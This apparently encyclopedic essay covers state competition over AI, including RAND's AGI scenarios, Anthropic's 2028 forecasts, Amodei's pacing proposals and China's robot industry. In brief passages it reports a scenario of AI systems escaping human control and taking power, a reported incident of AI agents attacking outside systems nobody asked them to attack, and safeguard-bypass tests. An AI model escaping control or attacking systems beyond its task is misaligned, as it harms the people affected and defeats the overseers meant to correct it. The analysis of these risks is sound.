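# Competition Between States for Advanced Technology and the Prospect of a Few Powers Dominating the Future

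## What it would mean for a few states to dominate through technology

States compete over technology because it changes how much they can produce and what they can do to one another. In the 2020s they compete most over artificial intelligence (AI), and the two main competitors are the United States and China. Some analysts expect AI to matter more than steam power or the atomic bomb did. If machines come to do most human work, including inventing better machines, a state that reaches that point well before the others might build a lead in wealth and weapons that nobody can ever close. It is uncertain whether a lead in AI could let one state, or a few, decide the future of the rest.

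Most arguments that a few states could dominate through technology centre on artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches human performance across most economically valuable tasks. Definitions differ. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, requires human-level performance on "a wide variety of tasks". RAND Europe (2025), a branch of the American research organisation RAND, counts only cognitive work. *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations* (Pavel, Ke and colleagues, 2025), also from RAND, requires AI that can do any intellectual task a human can. These differences matter for geopolitics. An AI that did nearly all of a country's desk work but no manual work would meet RAND Europe's definition, but the country would still need people to build its power stations and drones. Mitre and Predd, in *On the Geopolitics of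 AGI*, call the threshold "potentially unknowable". If they are right, nobody may be able to tell, even afterwards, who crossed it first.

Superintelligence is a further step, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. The boldest claims about permanent dominance concern superintelligence. The frontier means the most capable AI models that exist at a given time, and compute means the computer chips and data centres that companies and governments use to train and run AI. People who want to preserve a lead talk so much about compute because it is hard to copy. A trained model is software, and Pavel and colleagues point out that anyone who holds the files can upload them for others to download, whereas a data centre full of advanced chips has to be bought and powered.

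The best-known account of total dominance comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He says a state or project has a "decisive strategic advantage" when its lead, in technology and otherwise, is big enough for it to take complete control of the world. This is a very high bar, and a state that cleared it could still choose not to take control. Bostrom's rough analogy is the United States between 1945 and 1949, when it was the only nuclear power and may have had such an advantage or been able to get one. The advantage is relative, so it depends on how far the leader is ahead of its nearest rival rather than on how good its technology is in absolute terms.

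That is why Bostrom cares so much about speed. If going from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence takes a few weeks, a project six months ahead of its nearest rival would have superintelligence before the rival had begun that transition. If it takes thirty years, a six-month lead would hardly matter, and several states would go through the transition at the same time. We can therefore infer little from the size of a lead today without a view about how fast AI will advance. Researchers at RAND have since proposed a narrower idea, decisive economic advantage, for an economic lead that reinforces itself until a follower can no longer restore the balance.

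### Inventing first, producing more and coercing others

People who talk about "winning" the AI race usually conflate three advantages. A state can lead in invention, with its laboratories producing the most advanced technology. It can have the larger economy. And it can have the power to coerce other states into doing what they would otherwise refuse to do, whether by force, by threats or by withholding something they need. Having one of these advantages does not guarantee having another.

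Pavel and colleagues base one hopeful scenario on the premise that a technical lead in AI would give the United States a geopolitical advantage, but they say they do not know whether it would. A "fast follower", a country that adopts the leader's methods soon after the leader does, might gain the same benefits, or it might lack the compute to catch up. They compare AI to the internet, which the United States developed first and spread among its allies before the rest of the world got it. That gave Washington the leading role in governing the network but did not let it give orders to Beijing.

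Inferring coercive power from wealth is no safer, as the present distribution of output and military spending shows. Economists compare the size of economies by converting each country's output into dollars, either at market exchange rates or at purchasing power parity (PPP), which corrects for the fact that the same haircut or bridge costs less in China than in the United States. The two methods rank different economies first. According to the World Bank's *ICP 2021*, North America's high prices make its share of world output nearly ten percentage points larger at market rates than at PPP.

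| | Share of world output, market rates, 2026 | Share of world output, PPP, 2026 | Share of world military spending, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 26% | 15% | 33% |
| China | 17% | 20% | 12% |
| European Union | 18% | 14% | about 15% |

The output shares are calculated from the International Monetary Fund's (IMF) October 2025 projections. Statistics Times (2026), which republishes IMF data, puts the American economy at $31.8 trillion and the EU's at $22.5 trillion at market rates. A separate ranking by Statistics Times (2026) puts China $11.2 trillion behind the United States. The world total in the IMF's *Statistical Appendix* (2025) is $123.6 trillion. The PPP column is calculated from the same three sources and agrees with the IMF's later *Statistical Appendix* (2026), which puts China at 19.6% and the United States at 14.6% of world output for 2025.

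The market-rate column is the better guide to what a state can buy abroad, such as imported chips, while the PPP column is the better guide to what it can build and staff at home. An AI programme has to do both, so there is no single answer to whether the United States or China has the larger economy.

The military figures come from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2026), which counted $954 billion for the United States and estimated $336 billion for China. SIPRI gives no EU total, but the thirteen EU members among its forty biggest spenders add up to about $425 billion, and the other fourteen would raise the EU's share slightly. The European Defence Agency's *Defence Data 2025-2026* (2026) gives €418 billion for all 27 members, a fifth more than the year before. SIPRI converts at market exchange rates, which probably understates the forces that China's spending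 pays for.

The gap in military spending between the United States and China is narrowing. The United States spent 3.2 times as much as China in 2024 and 2.8 times as much in 2025. The ratio fell partly because Washington approved no new supplemental military aid for Ukraine. The gap is also partly a matter of choice, since China spends an estimated 1.7% of its output on its military and the United States 3.1%. At the American rate, China would have spent roughly $610 billion in 2025, close to two thirds of the American figure, with no growth in its economy.

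The EU is the clearest case of wealth without matching power to coerce. Its economy is nearly as large as that of the United States at purchasing power parity, and its members together outspend China on defence at market rates, but that money is split among 27 governments that have their own forces and often disagree. Higher military spending also doesn't reliably make other states comply. By SIPRI's estimates, Russia outspent Ukraine by more than two to one in 2025, yet its invasion had become a war of attrition. No state is close to dominance by Bostrom's standard. The United States accounts for a third of the world's military spending but cannot dictate to China or Russia, both of which have nuclear weapons.

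### RAND's eight scenarios

No state today is close to dominating the world. In July 2025, Pavel and colleagues described eight scenarios for how AGI could affect the distribution of power. They arrived at these by reviewing the literature, drafting scenarios and testing them in 26 interviews with AI researchers, geopolitical thinkers and former policymakers.

RAND arranged the eight futures along two axes. The first is how centralised AGI development is, meaning whether one actor leads it or several race closely. Expensive inputs and strict export controls (legal limits on selling chips and other technology abroad) favour a single leader, while a breakthrough that made training cheap would favour a close race. The second axis is whether AGI empowers the United States, its adversaries, or neither, with a further column for futures in which development halts. The table uses RAND's names for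 the futures.

| | Empowers the United States | Empowers its adversaries | Empowers neither | Development halts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Several actors race closely** | *Multilateral Coalition of Democracies Leads*: allies adopt AGI quickly and deny rivals the inputs | *Cold War 2*: the United States and China reach rough parity | *The Wild Frontier*: cheap AGI spreads to companies, criminals and small states | *The Corked Bottle*: a treaty follows an accident |
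| **One actor leads** | *The New '90s*: the United States pulls far ahead | *Authoritarian Advantage*: China deploys AGI widely while unrest ties America down | *The AGI Coup*: AI systems escape human control and take power | *Mushroom Cloud Computing*: China risks war rather than fall behind for good |

"The New '90s" comes closest to dominance by one state. American companies build AGI in an unusually close partnership with their government. AI proves much better at finding holes in computer security than at fixing them, which favours attackers, so the government takes direct control of development and decides not to let the technology spread. Other countries reach AGI more than a year later and its applications years later. This could be because export controls deprive China of compute, tight security at American laboratories prevents theft, or foreign researchers find no way around their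 shortage of chips. Meanwhile, American AGI speeds up research in materials, biology and manufacturing, which brings economic growth and military strength, and the US government decides who gets access and on what terms.

For this to happen, the United States must be more self-sufficient than in the coalition scenario, the AGI must do what its makers intend, and its spread through society must not undermine the state that controls it. Pavel and colleagues concede that historical analogies are weaker here, but they suggest America's position after the Cold War and Britain's early lead in the industrial revolution. Neither suggests that such dominance would be permanent. Britain's lead brought it global power in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, but other countries industrialised too.

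In "Cold War 2", two states, the United States and China, dominate instead of one. AGI stays so expensive that only large companies and states can afford it. Each country tries to deny the other research and resources but fails, and they end up with roughly equal AGI. RAND classes this as a gain for America's adversaries because the United States loses the clear economic and military edge it started with. The two then compete to tie other countries to their own AGI, and they deploy increasingly autonomous drones, ships and submarines against each other around Taiwan and in the South China Sea. Neither feels able to slow down, and they have little room to agree on safety, even though an accident could hurt both.

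The difference between these two futures may be smaller for a third country than it seems to policymakers in Washington. If the United States dominates alone, the country depends on it. Having two dominant powers may let the country choose which one to depend on, which is some benefit, but it would also have to live between two armed rivals.

"The Corked Bottle" begins with an accident, such as a malfunctioning AI that damages critical infrastructure. Frightened governments sign a treaty to restrict AGI development and let international monitors into their data centres, somewhat as the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 restricted nuclear weapons. The United States and China sign, and both cheat. Inspection is patchy, so each watches the other for indirect signs of a secret programme, like a run of scientific breakthroughs or a sudden change in economic growth. Pavel and colleagues call this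 a prisoner's dilemma because both would be better off if both complied, but each is afraid of complying alone. Development therefore slows and goes partly underground rather than stopping. Even this depends on the warning coming early, and on AGI remaining expensive enough that there are only a few actors to watch.

Pavel and colleagues offer the eight scenarios as illustrations that are "not meant to be predictions". They attach no probabilities to the scenarios and chose them for the size of their consequences rather than their likelihood, so the fact that two of the eight show American dominance does not give it a one-in-four chance. They also warn that they interviewed mainly AI experts, whose focus on technical matters may have shaped the result. The two axes are not independent, because what governments do before AGI arrives affects how many actors get it.

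The outcome axis measures gains and losses from the American point of view, which limits what it can show about a few powers dominating. Pavel and colleagues mention a fifth end state, in which the United States and its adversaries gain proportionally at the expense of the rest of the world, but they fold it into the first two columns because, they argue, such gains tend to favour one side. People outside the United States and China may have the most reason to worry about this fifth outcome. Pavel and colleagues also note that in the "Mushroom Cloud Computing" scenario, the belief that AGI will settle the contest could be enough to start a war, whether or not it is true.

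### Where analysts disagree

Five positions recur in the debate. Some analysts think the United States and its allies can stay ahead and should try to. Others think China could come out ahead. A third group focuses on Europe and other states, which could gain or lose power as technology changes. Sceptics of dominance disagree with all three, arguing that inventing a technology first does not give a state control over others, because the technology spreads and rivals learn to use it. The fifth position is that racing for dominance defeats its own purpose, whoever is ahead. These groups disagree about whether an early economic lead grows or fades, and whether a leader can stop rivals from catching up, for instance by keeping an advantage in compute. They also disagree about whether a lead in AI would bring military dominance, whether rivals would let that happen, and whether states gain by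 loosening regulation to move faster.

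## The case for the United States and its allies staying ahead

The best-known early version of this view is *Situational Awareness*, a book-length essay that Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published in June 2024. He thought AGI by 2027 was plausible, and that companies could then put millions of copies of it to work on AI research and make a decade of progress in a year or less, which would bring superintelligence soon afterwards. He argued that a country that had superintelligence even a year or two before its rivals would outclass them as thoroughly as the American-led coalition outclassed Iraq in 1991, and might be able to disable their nuclear forces. One chapter is titled "The Free World Must Prevail", but he didn't assume that it would, because he thought American laboratories guarded their secrets so badly that China could steal them.

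Aschenbrenner wanted the American government to take charge of AGI development, much as it had with the atomic bomb. He also argued that a country well ahead of its rivals could use part of its lead to slow down at the most dangerous stage and check its systems, while a country with a rival two months behind would not dare. Private companies still run AI development in the United States, so the government project has not come about, but the idea of using a lead for safety has lasted better.

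Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American AI company Anthropic, put more emphasis on alliances. In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, he proposed an "entente" of democracies that would secure the supply chain for AI, keep chips and chipmaking machines from adversaries, and use AI to gain robust military superiority. It would then offer a share of AI's benefits to countries that joined. He thought even a temporary advantage might be enough if democracies used it to set the terms on which everyone else got the technology. He hoped this would lead to an "eternal 1991", a lasting version of RAND's "New '90s" scenario.

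### American policy in 2026

The Trump administration agrees that the United States must stay ahead. In September 2026 the president told reporters in Ireland that "whoever wins AI wins", and he expected winning to help with the technology's risks too (Superville and Tang, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*, 2026). His treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, had already called China getting ahead America's "biggest risk" on AI (Seth, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*, 2026). Bessent said in September that if China were to pull away, "nothing else would matter" (ChinaTechNews, *Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win*, 2026).

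The policy combines export controls, a campaign to sell American AI abroad, and light regulation. Kratsios (2026), in *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, credited Vice President Vance with turning the conversation "from safety to opportunity". The White House still chose self-regulation after a run of safety failures at American companies. On 29 September OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's preferred name for AI). Trump called the accord "morally binding". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, describes it as a voluntary pact that calls for outside evaluators and independent board oversight.

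The administration has been less consistent about talking to Beijing. After meeting Xi Jinping in May, Trump said they had discussed "possibly working together for guardrails", according to Salvador (2026) in *President Trump’s AI Leadership is winning support*, written for a pro-Trump think tank. Xi came to Washington in September, and the White House took steps towards a hotline for reporting AI incidents. About a week later, Trump rejected calls to work with China on safety, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026). The next day, Stan (2026), in *Bessent says AI alarmism without solutions is not leadership*, reported that the United States would propose an incident warning system to China. These positions may be compatible, because a warning system helps two rivals avoid misreading an accident without slowing either of them down, whereas joint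 safety work might slow them.

### Anthropic's two scenarios for 2028

The most developed version of the argument is Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper that the company released in May. Anthropic expects that by 2028 there will be AI systems amounting to a "country of geniuses in a data center", and it sees the United States and China competing on four fronts:

- **Intelligence:** which countries develop the most capable models.
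- **Domestic adoption:** which countries put AI to best use in their own businesses and public services.
- **Global distribution:** whose chips and models the world economy runs on.
- **Resilience:** which countries stay politically stable while their economies change.

Anthropic ranks intelligence first because better models win more users at home and customers abroad. But it concedes that China could make up for weaker models by adopting them faster and selling them cheaply. It says little about resilience, though success on the other fronts could make resilience harder. Rapid automation may cost a country jobs just as fast, and Amodei thinks lasting job losses are a real possibility. RAND's "Authoritarian Advantage" scenario starts from much the same worry.

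In May 2026 Anthropic estimated that American models were "at least several months" ahead of the best Chinese ones. It thinks the United States and its allies could extend this lead to 12 to 24 months by 2028 and make it last. To do so, they would have to close gaps in export controls, stop Chinese laboratories from distilling American models (training their own models on the outputs), and adopt AI faster. Anthropic gives no calculation for the 12 to 24 months.

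An American lead in AI should grow, because a laboratory with more compute can run more experiments, discover more ways to train models efficiently, and use its better models to help build their successors. Talented researchers also go where the most advanced work is done. A large lead makes the United States a more attractive partner too, and each new partner enlarges both the market for American AI and the group of countries setting rules for it. This diplomatic advantage is more fragile than the technical one, because it depends on other governments wanting to be customers of the strongest country, and they might prefer to hedge.

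| | Washington closes the gaps | Washington leaves them open |
|---|---|---|
| **Models** | American models are 12 to 24 months ahead and pulling away | Chinese models are a few months behind |
| **Economy** | American AI is the backbone of the world economy and growth is unprecedented | China puts near-frontier AI to work faster than its rivals do, in business and in its armed forces |
| **Cyber power** | Defenders use AI to repair weak systems and make it harder for Chinese hackers to get in and stay in | Chinese military hackers gain further access to infrastructure in most countries |
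| **World markets** | Chinese firms compete only in a narrow group of autocracies | Cheap Huawei and Alibaba data centres spread, especially in poorer countries |
| **Safety** | Democracies have time to set rules, and leverage to bring Beijing into talks | Companies on both sides feel pressure to release models with less testing, and governments hesitate to regulate |

Neither future gives the United States a decisive strategic advantage in Bostrom's sense. Even in the good one, China matches the American models of 2028 by 2029 or 2030, and in the bad one American models are still slightly ahead. If "a few months" means three, China is nine to twenty-one months further behind in the good future than in the bad one. Whether that difference is decisive depends on how much AI improves in that time, as Bostrom's argument about speed implies.

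The scenarios also vary policy and outcome together. Anthropic describes no future in which Washington tightens its controls and China still catches up, or one in which Washington leaves gaps in them and stays well ahead. The scenarios therefore illustrate the claim that policy will decide the contest but don't provide evidence for it.

### The argument as four premises

Put together, Aschenbrenner, Amodei and Anthropic are making an argument of this form:

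1. **AI power is large.** A state with much better AI than its rivals will have much more economic and military power.
2. **A lead compounds.** Being ahead makes it easier to get further ahead.
3. **A lead can be kept.** The United States and its allies can stop China from catching up, chiefly through their advantage in compute.
4. **AI is safer in democratic hands.** The world is better off if democracies reach the most powerful systems first and set the rules.

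Proponents conclude that democracies should build a lead now and defend it. Only the fourth premise makes this an argument for an American lead. The first three don't favour any country, and a strategist in Beijing could accept the first two, worry about the third, and conclude that China must hurry.

Anthropic supports the fourth premise partly with an argument about repression. Autocrats have always needed people to watch, arrest and shoot other people, and AI could remove the limit on their power that comes from those people sometimes refusing. Anthropic points to Xinjiang, where Chinese security agencies already combine facial recognition, biometric records and communications surveillance on a scale that human officers could not manage alone. This is a serious argument, and it does not depend on forecasts about superintelligence.

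The evidence on safety practice is weaker. Anthropic notes that only 3 of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluations as of 2025. It also cites American government tests that used a common trick for bypassing safeguards, in which a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models. Those figures concern misuse by customers. The loss-of-control incident that most alarmed Amodei in 2026 happened at OpenAI, where a swarm of AI agents attacked outside systems that nobody had asked them to attack. Anthropic had similar, milder incidents. American companies may disclose more than Chinese ones, but their record doesn't show that a democratic government makes its companies careful.

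### Amodei's later essays

In June 2026 Amodei restated the first premise more strongly in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He expects AI to become "the dominant source of military and economic power for any nation". If a data centre held the equivalent of 100 million geniuses, a government could, for example, assign ten million to military strategy and another ten million to drone manufacture. A country facing a rival three years ahead might be like medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War. Three years is longer than the 12 to 24 months Anthropic hopes to lock in, so we can't infer from this comparison how much advantage the shorter lead would give.

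Amodei also described the coalition in more detail. Members would share chips and chipmaking machines and deny them to adversaries, use AI to defend each other, and promise not to use it for repression. He would start with like-minded democracies and admit other countries as they met the standards, ideally until the whole world had joined. At home, he asked for mandatory outside testing of frontier models and government power to block dangerous ones, modeled on aviation safety.

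By September Amodei wanted to slow AI development. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that the OpenAI incident suggested what a more capable swarm might do. He proposed that companies admit outside evaluators with employee-like access, that democracies coordinate limits on the pace of progress, and that they then seek agreement with authoritarian governments. He remained firm on China, asking Washington to withhold powerful chips and chipmaking equipment. *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reported the Chinese commerce ministry's objections. In November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still held that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first".

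The four premises therefore still hold, but the lead now has a different use. In May Anthropic wanted to extend it, and by September Amodei wanted to use some of it to allow more time for safety research, as Aschenbrenner had suggested. Amodei thinks an extra year or two of this research could greatly reduce the danger. But *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) reports that he also thinks democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead, and in May Anthropic estimated that lead at several months. The United States could take the time he wants only after securing the larger lead, and it might then have to use all of it. Amodei argues that export controls and coordination can extend the time available.

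Critics attack this compromise from both sides. The hawkish complaint is the title of Leavy (2026), *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks making superintelligence safe would take many years of slowdown, far more than any American lead could cover. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, seek an international deal, and resume competing only if China refused. Anthropic's first steps are small by either standard. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’*, lists a 14-day wait before a new model may help improve the next one and a delay of at least six weeks in training its next model.

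### Anthropic's interest in the outcome

Anthropic sells the technology and would gain from the policies it asks for. Export controls hold back its Chinese competitors, a law against distillation would protect its models from cheap imitation, and a government campaign for American AI would bring it customers. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) observes that Amodei's company was winning the commercial race when he proposed slowing it, and was telling investors about a market worth $30 trillion. Anthropic has since sold shares to the public.

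Some of Anthropic's proposals would cost it money, including mandatory tests that could block a release, but shared limits on speed may benefit whichever company is ahead. This is a reason to give less weight to claims that rest on Anthropic's judgement alone, such as the figure of 12 to 24 months, though it does not make the argument wrong.

### Objections and replies

Bauschard complains that Amodei never says what it means to lead. A country can be ahead in frontier models, cyber defence, robotics or manufacturing, and different countries may be ahead in each. He wants to know whether an advantage works outside a benchmark, whether it can defeat the other side's countermeasures, and whether it will outlast the next model release. Anthropic's four fronts partly answer him, and the company dislikes the word "race" because it suggests a finish line. But Anthropic does not say how to weigh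 the fronts against each other. If China were six months behind on models and a year ahead on adoption, we could not tell from Anthropic's framework who was leading.

Bauschard also doubts that a better model translates into power, because making drones, for example, still requires minerals, factories and trained engineers. Anthropic replies that a government could field a new capability in targeting or cyberattack within weeks, and that AI will speed up research on chips and materials, so a lead in one technology will spread to others. The reply is most convincing for cyber power, where the product is software. With access to Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that finds security flaws, the makers of the Firefox browser fixed more security bugs in a month than in all of 2025, but Anthropic has no comparable evidence for drones or factories.

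An American lead also raises the question of who would control the AI systems. Amodei fears that such systems might escape human control, which would mean escaping American control too, and this is his reason for pacing. Even if they stay obedient, it matters whom they obey, and Amodei writes that neither governments nor companies can safely have full charge of them. He wants courts or legislatures to be able to restrain autonomous weapons, and he wants a ban on using those weapons at home and limits on the government's bulk purchase of personal data.

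Most of these checks are still proposals. Chitwood (2026) reports in *Trump Says the Only AI Guardrail Needed* that Trump said the only guardrail AI needs is "a strong and smart president", and Garekar (2026) writes in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* that Congress is divided and inactive on regulation. Defenders of the American lead can answer that the United States should be compared with the Chinese Communist Party, and that American voters can at least remove a president and judges can overrule one. This protects Americans more than it protects citizens of allied countries, who have no vote in the United States. Amodei promises that coalition members would keep full authority over their own affairs, but in Anthropic's good scenario every leading laboratory is American, and an ally that relied on those laboratories might find it hard to refuse Washington anything important.

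## The case that China could come out ahead

Analysts who think China could come out ahead mostly base their case on manufacturing rather than research. They reason that AI models are software, and that the best ones may stay only months apart. If every large country can get as much expert thinking as it wants, each is limited by how fast it can turn designs into power stations, machines and weapons. China manufactures more than any other country. The research firm Rhodium Group argues in *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* that American debates focus too much on chips, models and cloud computing, where the United States is strong, and so miss areas where China is likely to do well.

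On this view, China could come out ahead without inventing AGI first if its models are good enough and it puts them to work faster than its rivals, as in Anthropic's worse scenario for 2028.

### China's manufacturing base

Chinese factories installed 295,000 industrial robots in 2024, more than the rest of the world combined. In 2025 they installed 354,000, or 59% of the world total, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*. The United States overtook Japan that year to become the second-largest market, but installed about a ninth as many robots as China.

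| | Robots installed, 2025 | Change from 2024 | Robots per 10,000 manufacturing workers, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 354,000 | +20% | 166 |
| United States | 38,500 | +12% | 307 |
| Japan | 36,200 | −19% | 446 |
| South Korea | 30,000 | −1% | 1,220 |
| Germany | just under 25,000 | −8% | 449 |

Counting America's allies narrows the gap. Germany accounts for 41% of the EU's installations, so the whole EU installed about 60,000. The EU, the United States, Japan and South Korea together installed roughly 165,000, a little under half of China's total. A coalition of the kind Amodei wants would therefore face a gap of about two to one, instead of the nine to one that the United States faces alone.

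China's advantage extends well beyond robots. It generates more than twice as much electricity as the United States, which matters for data centres as well as factories. It makes most of the world's lithium-ion batteries and small drones, and its shipyards deliver more than half of the world's new commercial tonnage. These industries share suppliers. *Is China Leading the Robotics Revolution?* (Grant-Chapman, Li and colleagues, 2026), written for a Washington think tank, describes how Chinese robot makers can buy motors, sensors and batteries quickly and cheaply from nearby firms. It cites an estimate that the materials for a robotic arm cost less than half as much in China as in the United States.

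A decade ago China imported nearly three quarters of its robots, but Chinese firms now supply more than half. Subsidies helped: the government gave the industry more than $20 billion in late 2024 and early 2025, and some cities pay part of the price when a local factory buys a local robot. But Grant-Chapman and colleagues think China's huge manufacturing sector mattered more, because it gave robot makers both suppliers and customers. The manufacturing sector may also help China with AI. Companies have to collect data on how to handle objects from working machines, because they can't download it from the internet as laboratories did with text, and Chinese companies have the most machines.

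Some of these numbers may be inflated, because subsidies give firms a reason to exaggerate how many robots they buy, and start-ups have a reason to overstate their orders. Most industrial robots also repeat one narrow job, such as welding, so a large stock of them is useful but far from a workforce that can do anything a person can. Companies sold only about 16,000 humanoid robots worldwide in 2025, most of them Chinese, and in many demonstrations a person was steering the robot remotely.

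### The dispute over robot density

China looks less impressive when we compare its robots with its workforce. The usual measure is robot density, the number of industrial robots per 10,000 manufacturing workers. The International Federation of Robotics' *Global Robot Density in Factories Doubled in Seven Years* ranked China third in the world for 2023, with 470, ahead of Germany and Japan. The federation's *Robot Density Surges in Europe Asia and Americas*, published in April 2026, ranked China 22nd for 2024, with 166.

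In *China's Robot Density is Overstated*, the blogger ameliakmichael had already traced the error to an undercount of workers. China had about 1.76 million industrial robots in 2023, so a density of 470 robots per 10,000 manufacturing workers implies only 37 million workers. That is close to an official count that leaves out private and rural companies. China's 2023 census found 105 million manufacturing employees, plus 18 million self-employed people. Using the 105 million, the blogger calculated a density of 167.

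The near match between 167 and 166 is partly luck, because the two figures are for different years. China had just over two million robots in 2024, so a density of 166 implies about 122 million workers. Unlike the blogger, the federation therefore seems to have included the self-employed.

On the corrected figures, American manufacturers have nearly twice as many robots per worker as Chinese ones, which reverses a popular claim. Grant-Chapman and colleagues give the corrected 166 in one passage but use the old 470 in another, where they argue that the United States has an "automation gap" to close. Demaitre (2026), in *IFR reports robot density increase across Europe, Asia, and the Americas*, quotes a robotics specialist as saying the industry would have to "rethink how we see China as a robot power". The president of an American trade association still expected China to climb the ranking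 quickly.

Density measures how thoroughly a country has automated, while the total stock is a better guide to how much it can make. The case for China rests on the total, which the correction does not change. The correction does weaken the idea that Chinese factories are generally more advanced, but it also means China has more left to automate.

### The industrial explosion

Factories would matter far more if they could build more factories. Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar explain how this might happen in *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a research note from Forethought, an organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. In an industrial explosion, automated factories and robots build more factories and robots, which in turn build still more. Davidson and Hadshar expect this to begin after an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves AI faster and faster, and to be slower at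 first. Data on physical work is expensive to collect, and a company would need years to build millions of robots, whereas it can run millions of copies of a new AI model as soon as it has trained one.

Davidson and Hadshar, of Forethought, think it would begin with AI-directed human labour, which they estimate could raise physical output about tenfold. Workers would wear cameras and microphones, and AI systems would advise each of them in real time, redesign production lines and coordinate large projects. Workers would become about twice as productive, better management would triple output again, and office workers who had lost their jobs to AI would double the manual workforce. Multiplied together, these gains come to twelvefold, which Davidson and Hadshar round down. The estimate is loose, because it is based on how far the best workers and firms outperform the average and leaves out the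 extra machines and materials that ten times as much output would need.

Because people can only work so fast, firms would gradually replace them with robots until factories ran without human workers. A network of factories would make both the parts and the machines that produce them, so the network would grow without any single robot having to copy itself. Davidson and Hadshar measure the speed of this growth by how long the number of robots takes to double. They estimate the first doubling time in two ways, assuming today's physical technology and abundant AI to run it.

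One way to estimate how fast industry could grow is to compare what factories produce with what they cost. American manufacturing in 2022 used physical capital worth about twice its yearly output, so if it made only factories and machines, it could double in about two years. If AI directed the work better, growth might be two to four times faster, and the doubling would take a year or less.

The other method estimates how long a humanoid robot would take to pay for itself. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked day and night and was twice as productive as the average worker would do $240,000 worth of work a year, so if it cost $100,000, it would pay for itself in five months. But that price assumes the maker can rent factory space. Doubling the number of robots would require new factories, which take a year or two to build and cost much more if built in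 a hurry. After allowing for this, and for cheap AI engineering, Forethought again estimates that the number of robots could double in about a year or less.

Davidson and Hadshar say in their main text that the first doubling might take about a year, but in an appendix they say a few years. The world's robots last took six years to double, while China's took three, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *China Tops World Record of 2 Million Factory Robots* (2025). The slower estimate would therefore be little faster than China's latest doubling, although building today's robots takes millions of people.

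The growth becomes explosive only if it accelerates. Manufacturing usually gets cheaper with experience, and robots that are twice as easy to make can multiply twice as fast. Judging from cost records in other industries, Forethought expects the number of robots to double between one and five times before the growth rate doubles. If it takes three doublings, and the first takes a year, then the first three take three years, the next three take eighteen months, and the three after that take nine months. The number of robots grows about 500-fold in just over five years. If the first doubling takes three years instead, the same growth takes nearly sixteen, so the disagreement between the main text and the appendix matters a great deal.

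Eventually even robot factories would reach physical limits, and Davidson and Hadshar think nanotechnology would then take over, with tiny machines assembling structures on an atomic scale. Small things can multiply faster than large ones. Fruit fly populations can double in days and rat populations in about six weeks, so Forethought takes days or weeks as the fastest plausible doubling time. This part is much more speculative because it relies on extending experience curves across a billionfold increase in robots. Davidson and Hadshar also concede that one slow-improving input, such as factory buildings, could hold back everything else.

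### What a larger base would be worth

AI-directed labour would multiply what a country's workers already produce. China has 105 million manufacturing employees and the United States has about 13 million, so the same multiple would add more output in China, even though American workers each produce more.

When factories can build factories, a country with a larger industrial base is some number of doublings ahead. Based on its robot density and manufacturing workforce, I estimate that the United States has about 400,000 industrial robots, a fifth of China's total, so it would need 2.3 doublings to match China. At one doubling a year, the United States would need a head start of 28 months to cancel China's advantage, which is longer than the 12 to 24 months that Anthropic hopes for.

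But robots are only a small part of a factory. China's manufacturing value added is less than twice that of the United States at market exchange rates, and an American head start of a year in AI would cancel that lead. So it isn't obvious that China's manufacturing base would outweigh a large American lead in AI. It would easily outweigh a lead of three or four months, unless growth had already become much faster.

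This arithmetic assumes that both countries expand at the same rate. China might expand faster because it has more suppliers close by and more existing factories, which Forethought expects firms to convert to robot production before they need to build new ones. The United States might expand faster if its AI were better at running factories.

If nanotechnology let industrial capacity double every week, the existing industrial base would hardly matter. A fivefold advantage would amount to a lead of a little over two weeks, and the country that developed nanotechnology first would probably stay ahead. The case for China is therefore strongest if progress in the physical world is fairly slow.

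### What Beijing wants from AI

China's official policy fits the argument about factories. In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued its "AI+" opinions, a plan to use AI throughout the economy and public services. The plan calls for adoption of smart devices and AI agents to exceed 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030, and for China to become an "intelligent" economy and society by 2035.

China's 15th Five-Year Plan, for 2026 to 2030, gives robots a central place in the country's industry and directs AI research towards physical uses, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *China Makes AI-powered Robots Core of National Strategy* (2026). In March 2025, China's planning agency also announced a fund meant to steer $137 billion into AI and robotics start-ups over 20 years.

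It is harder to tell whether Beijing is pursuing AGI at all. CNAS considers four interpretations of what is happening in China and concludes that Beijing's approach is a "messy and still-developing mix" of all four. It finds that AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing but does not guide Chinese AI the way it guides Silicon Valley, and might never do so.

Chan (2026), in *Competing AI Strategies for the US and China*, told a congressional committee that Chinese policymakers are not aiming for AGI and want to use AI as a general-purpose technology. American Affairs calls this perhaps the most influential view in China and compares it to how countries have used electricity. Policymakers who hold this view care less about who has the best model in a given month than about how many factories and hospitals use AI.

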